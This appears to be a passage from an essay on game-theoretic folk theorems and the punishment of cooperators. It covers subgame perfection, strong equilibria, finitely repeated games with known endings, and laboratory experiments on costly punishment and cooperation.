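Many readers of the post objected that nobody would punish a person for making things better. One put this more formally in a comment on a follow-up post, *Explaining “Hell is Game Theory Folk Theorems”*, arguing that the example isn't subgame-perfect because once someone has chosen 30, the others have no incentive to respond with 100.

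The objection is correct for the version in the follow-up post, where everyone responds to a low setting by choosing 100 forever. Once that has begun, no prisoner can make the future any worse, so each should turn their dial down at once.

It is wrong about Taylor's own rule. A prisoner who refuses to join in a round at 100 gains 0.7 degrees of relief but causes another round at 100, when the temperature would otherwise have gone back to 99. The second row of the table shows that refusing brings no net gain if the next round counts at least 0.7 as much as this one. In the first row, a slightly lower weight is enough. Checking single departures like these is enough, because if some longer series of departures brought a net gain, a single one would too. For prisoners this patient, the rule is an equilibrium after every history.

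Manea points out that it is hard to punish someone whose payoffs are identical to one's own, since the others can't reward the punishers without rewarding the offender too. All the prisoners have identical payoffs, so Fudenberg and Maskin's theorem for three or more players doesn't cover them. *The Folk Theorems for Repeated Games* (Benoît and Krishna, 1996) uses a version by Wen that does. It replaces the minmax payoff with an "effective" one, which lets any player with the same interests make the best response. The two payoffs are the same for the prisoners, because if the others all choose 100, any one of them can bring the temperature down to 99.3 and no further. Patient prisoners can therefore be stuck at any temperature below that.

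A lower target temperature is easier to sustain. If the normal target is 80 and the punishment is still one round at 100, turning a dial down makes the next round 20 degrees hotter. The rule then holds even if players value that round only 0.035 times as much as the present one.

### Ways out of the heat

A Nash equilibrium only has to withstand one person changing at a time. If two prisoners keep their dials at 30, the temperature is at most 98.6 even when the other 98 choose 100. Both are better off than at 99, so the others can't punish them enough to stop them. Some game theorists require a strong Nash equilibrium, from which no group can profitably depart together. This requirement rules out everyone choosing 99 but allows everyone choosing 30.

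The prisoners wouldn't need to talk to each other first. One of them could keep choosing 30 until somebody noticed and joined in, and waiting would leave that prisoner only 0.3 degrees a round worse off than obeying. Under the rule, the others ignore this evidence and go on expecting obedience. One of Taylor's characters concedes that this is a limitation of Nash equilibrium.

But two people are enough only because 99 is so close to the worst possible temperature. If the target were 80, 29 prisoners would have to act together to do better than obeying while the rest chose 100. A target of 80 is therefore more worrying than one of 99, since it takes less patience to sustain and a larger group to escape.

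Another weakness is that nobody has to punish while everyone obeys, so a prisoner who would choose 99 even after someone else turned a dial down does just as well as one who follows the whole rule. If enough prisoners drift into this habit, the threat disappears and prisoners gain by turning their dials down. Occasional slips of the dials would prevent the drift, because a prisoner who stayed at 99 in a round meant for 100 would save everyone a hundredth of a degree but bring on another round at 100.

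It is also hard to see how the prisoners would come to follow such a rule. One commenter on the follow-up post simulated players who could always choose 30, always choose 100, choose at random or follow the rule. Each player switched strategy one time in eight, favouring strategies that had done well. In all ten runs, every player ended up choosing 30. The players started with random strategies, so the simulation tests whether they would fall into the bad equilibrium but does not test how long they would stay if they began there.

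### When the travelers know the last round

Suppose Lucy and Pete know they will play exactly ten rounds of the original game. They will claim $2 in the tenth, because no later round can reward them for claiming more. Nothing they do in the ninth round can change this, so they claim $2 in the ninth as well, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Each gets $20 in total instead of $1,000. Even an empty threat wouldn't help, because Lucy has no way to hold Pete below the $2 a round he expects anyway.

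The prisoners also avoid the bad outcome if they know which round is last, at least if they make only credible threats. They all choose 30 in the last round, and therefore in every round before it.

The punishing action first becomes useful when the game is repeated. Suppose the travelers play two rounds with the box on the form. Both plan to claim 100 in the first round. In the second, they claim 2 if both claimed 100 and punish each other otherwise. Undercutting gains a traveler $1 in the first round but costs $7 in the second, because the traveler loses $5 instead of getting $2. Both second-round outcomes are equilibria of the single game, so the threat is credible. Each traveler earns $102, instead of the $4 from claiming 2 in both rounds. Over ten rounds, they can claim 100 in the first nine and earn $902 each.

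Benoit and Krishna (1985), in *Finitely Repeated Games*, prove a general result of this kind. Under weak conditions, a long enough game with a known end has subgame-perfect equilibria whose average payoffs come close to any that the folk theorem allows. One sufficient condition, as they explain in their 1996 paper, is that every player has two one-shot equilibria with different payoffs. The original traveler's dilemma has only one equilibrium, so it doesn't qualify. The box adds a second and worse one, which gives the travelers something to lose in the last round. (It also lets in the bad averages, down to −$5.)

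The number of final rounds the plan needs depends on *p*. At *p* = 80, a traveler who undercuts gains $79 and risks losing only $7 in each final round. The travelers would therefore have to claim 2 in the last twelve rounds to deter undercutting before then.

An endless game isn't always enough to support cooperation either. Benoît and Krishna describe a prisoner's dilemma in which the weight on the next round starts close to 1 but falls towards one half as the game goes on. With one set of payoffs, the players never cooperate, however patient they are at first, because the threat of punishment eventually becomes too weak and cooperation unravels in the earlier rounds. With a slightly smaller temptation to defect, any payoffs allowed by the folk theorem are possible. In their view, cooperation depends on a large enough threat in the later part of the game, whether or not the game ends.

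The two-round plan is vulnerable to renegotiation. If Pete undercuts in the first round, he could point out to Lucy before the second that both of them would now be better off claiming 2 than punishing each other. If she would agree, the threat of punishment gives him no reason not to undercut. In *Renegotiation in Finitely Repeated Games* (1993), Benoit and Krishna study equilibria that survive such renegotiation. They find that as the game gets longer, the average payoffs from these equilibria approach either a single point or a connected set of efficient outcomes. The traveler's dilemma is an example of the first case. The travelers would always agree not to punish in the last round, so they would have no threat to use in the round before it, and they would claim 2 throughout.

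### Do people believe empty threats?

Subgame perfection assumes that people ignore threats that would be costly to carry out. Goeree and Holt tested this in *Ten Little Treasures of Game Theory and Ten Intuitive Contradictions*, with a game in which two players move in turn. The first player can end the game with a sure 70 cents, leaving 60 for the second. Otherwise, the second player chooses between taking 50 cents, which gives the first player 90, and punishing, which gives the first player only 60.

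In one version, the second player had to give up 40 cents to punish, which left 10 cents. The results fit the theory well, as the first player took the risk in 88 percent of pairs and no second player punished. In the other version, the second player had to give up only 2 cents to punish, which left 48 cents. The threat is still empty in theory, but 32 percent of the first players chose the safe option. They had good reason to, because nearly half of the second players who got the chance to punish did so.

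People responded to the cost of punishing here much as they respond to the size of *p* in the traveler's dilemma, although neither changes the equilibrium.

### Credible and empty threats in the laboratory

Bayer, in *On the credibility of punishment in finitely repeated social-dilemma games*, tested whether a threat works better if carrying it out is part of an equilibrium. In Adelaide, 118 students each played five six-round prisoner's dilemmas, each with a new partner. In each round, mutual cooperation paid each player 5 and mutual defection paid each player 2. A player who defected against a cooperator got 8, and the cooperator got nothing.

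Two groups also had a punishing action. If only one player punished, that player got −1 and the other got −4. In one group, both players got −5 if both punished, so a player facing punishment did better not to punish back. Mutual punishment was therefore not an equilibrium, and the threat of it was not credible in a game with a known end. In the other group, both players got −1 if both punished, which made mutual punishment an equilibrium and the threat credible.

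| | No punishing action | Threat not credible | Threat credible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative choices per pair, out of 12 | 4.15 | 5.75 | 5.53 |
| Punishing choices in the last round | – | 16.7% | 23.7% |
| Total earnings per pair | 39.4 | 34.2 | 33.7 |

Both punishing actions increased cooperation by about the same amount. Students in both groups punished most often in the last round, when punishment could no longer influence anyone's behaviour. Bayer concludes that they punished out of resentment, and that this resentment made the threat believable whether or not it was part of an equilibrium.

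The last-round behaviour is strong evidence that people punish for reasons other than future gain. The comparison between the two groups is harder to interpret, because the credible threat was also the milder one. With two rounds left, a player who defected gained 3 and stood to lose only 3 from mutual punishment in the last round, whereas the potential loss in the other group was 7. If credibility made threats more effective and mildness made them less so, the two effects could have cancelled out.

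Punishing also lowered the students' earnings. In about 30 percent of the games where punishing was possible, the pair earned less than the 24 they would have got by defecting in every round. Students were most likely to punish just after being punished.

The threat that Bayer calls non-credible would be credible in an endless game. Suppose both players punish for one round after any defection, then cooperate again, and repeat the punishment if either fails to take part. A player who refuses to punish gains 1 now but loses 10 in the next round, by getting −5 instead of 5. This rule is subgame-perfect if players weight the next round at least 0.3 times as much as the current one. Threatening to defect forever would require a weight of 0.5. So players can credibly threaten to use an action that is strictly dominated in the single game, provided they don't know when the game will end.

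### Winners don't punish

*Winners don't punish* (Dreber, Rand and colleagues, 2008) reports an experiment close to this endless version. In it, 104 people in the Boston area played prisoner's dilemmas in which each round had a 75 percent chance of leading to another. Some players could pay 1 unit to make the other player lose 4. This option lowered the minmax payoff from 0 to −3, because the best response to a punisher was to defect.

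The experiment had two versions, which differed in how much a player gained from the other's cooperation:

| Units received when the other player cooperates | Cooperation without punishing action | Cooperation with it | Punishing choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 21.2% | 52.4% | 7.6% |
| 3 | 43.0% | 59.7% | 5.8% |

Although cooperation rose a lot, average earnings didn't change significantly in either version, because the cost of punishing cancelled the gain. Some pairs did badly. In one six-round game, one player punished the other for defecting, the other punished back, and they finished with −20 and −14.

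Players who punished more earned less. In the first version, the five highest earners never punished anyone. To check whether the punishers had just been unlucky in their partners, Dreber and colleagues looked only at how people responded to a defection. Those who earned most usually defected in return, while those who earned least tended to punish.

This is good evidence that punishing was a poor choice for the individual, but it doesn't show that everyone would have been better off if nobody had punished. The high earners played in a group where defectors had reason to fear punishment, and they may have benefited from that fear without paying to punish. The control groups, where nobody could punish, cooperated much less and earned about the same.

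### Who gets punished, and when it helps

The folk theorem allows players to punish behaviour that harms no one, and real people sometimes do. Hauser, Nowak and Rand, in *Punishment does not promote cooperation under exploration dynamics*, cite many experiments in which some people paid to punish cooperators. These experiments make Taylor's prisoners a little less strange, but they don't show that anyone would keep a whole group in misery this way.

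Hauser and colleagues then studied how such behaviour affects the evolution of cooperation. In their model, people decide whether to contribute to a common fund and can then pay to punish one another. Earlier models had let cooperators punish defectors but not the reverse. In those models, frequent mutations keep supplying punishers, and cooperation can spread. But if the model allows every kind of punisher, mutations produce punishers of cooperators as often as punishers of defectors. The two effects cancel, and punishment no longer helps cooperation. As in models of the traveler's dilemma with high mutation rates, the result depends heavily on which strategies the modeller lets mutation supply.

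One of the largest experiments on the subject suggests that punishment can be very useful or very harmful. In *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games*, Alsobay, Rand and colleagues (2025) had 7,100 people play a public goods game in groups of 2 to 20 for up to 30 rounds. Each player decided how much to put into a shared fund, which the experimenters multiplied and divided equally among the group. Across 360 conditions, they varied 14 features of the game, including whether players could punish.

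In the first wave, punishment raised average contributions from 73 to 80 percent of what players had, but lowered average earnings from 0.71 to 0.63, on a scale where 0 is what the group earns if nobody contributes and 1 is what it earns if everybody contributes everything. The effect on earnings varied widely between settings. In a second wave, which repeated each condition 8 to 12 times, punishment raised earnings from 0.63 to 0.81 in the most favourable setting and lowered them from 0.72 to 0.40 in the least favourable.

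The best predictor of punishment's effect was whether players could talk to each other through a chat window. The number of rounds also mattered, but how much a longer game improved the effect depended on whether players could talk. Two-player theory gives reasons to expect talk to matter, but no clear direction, because talking can help players agree on what deserves punishment and can also help them agree not to carry out a threat.
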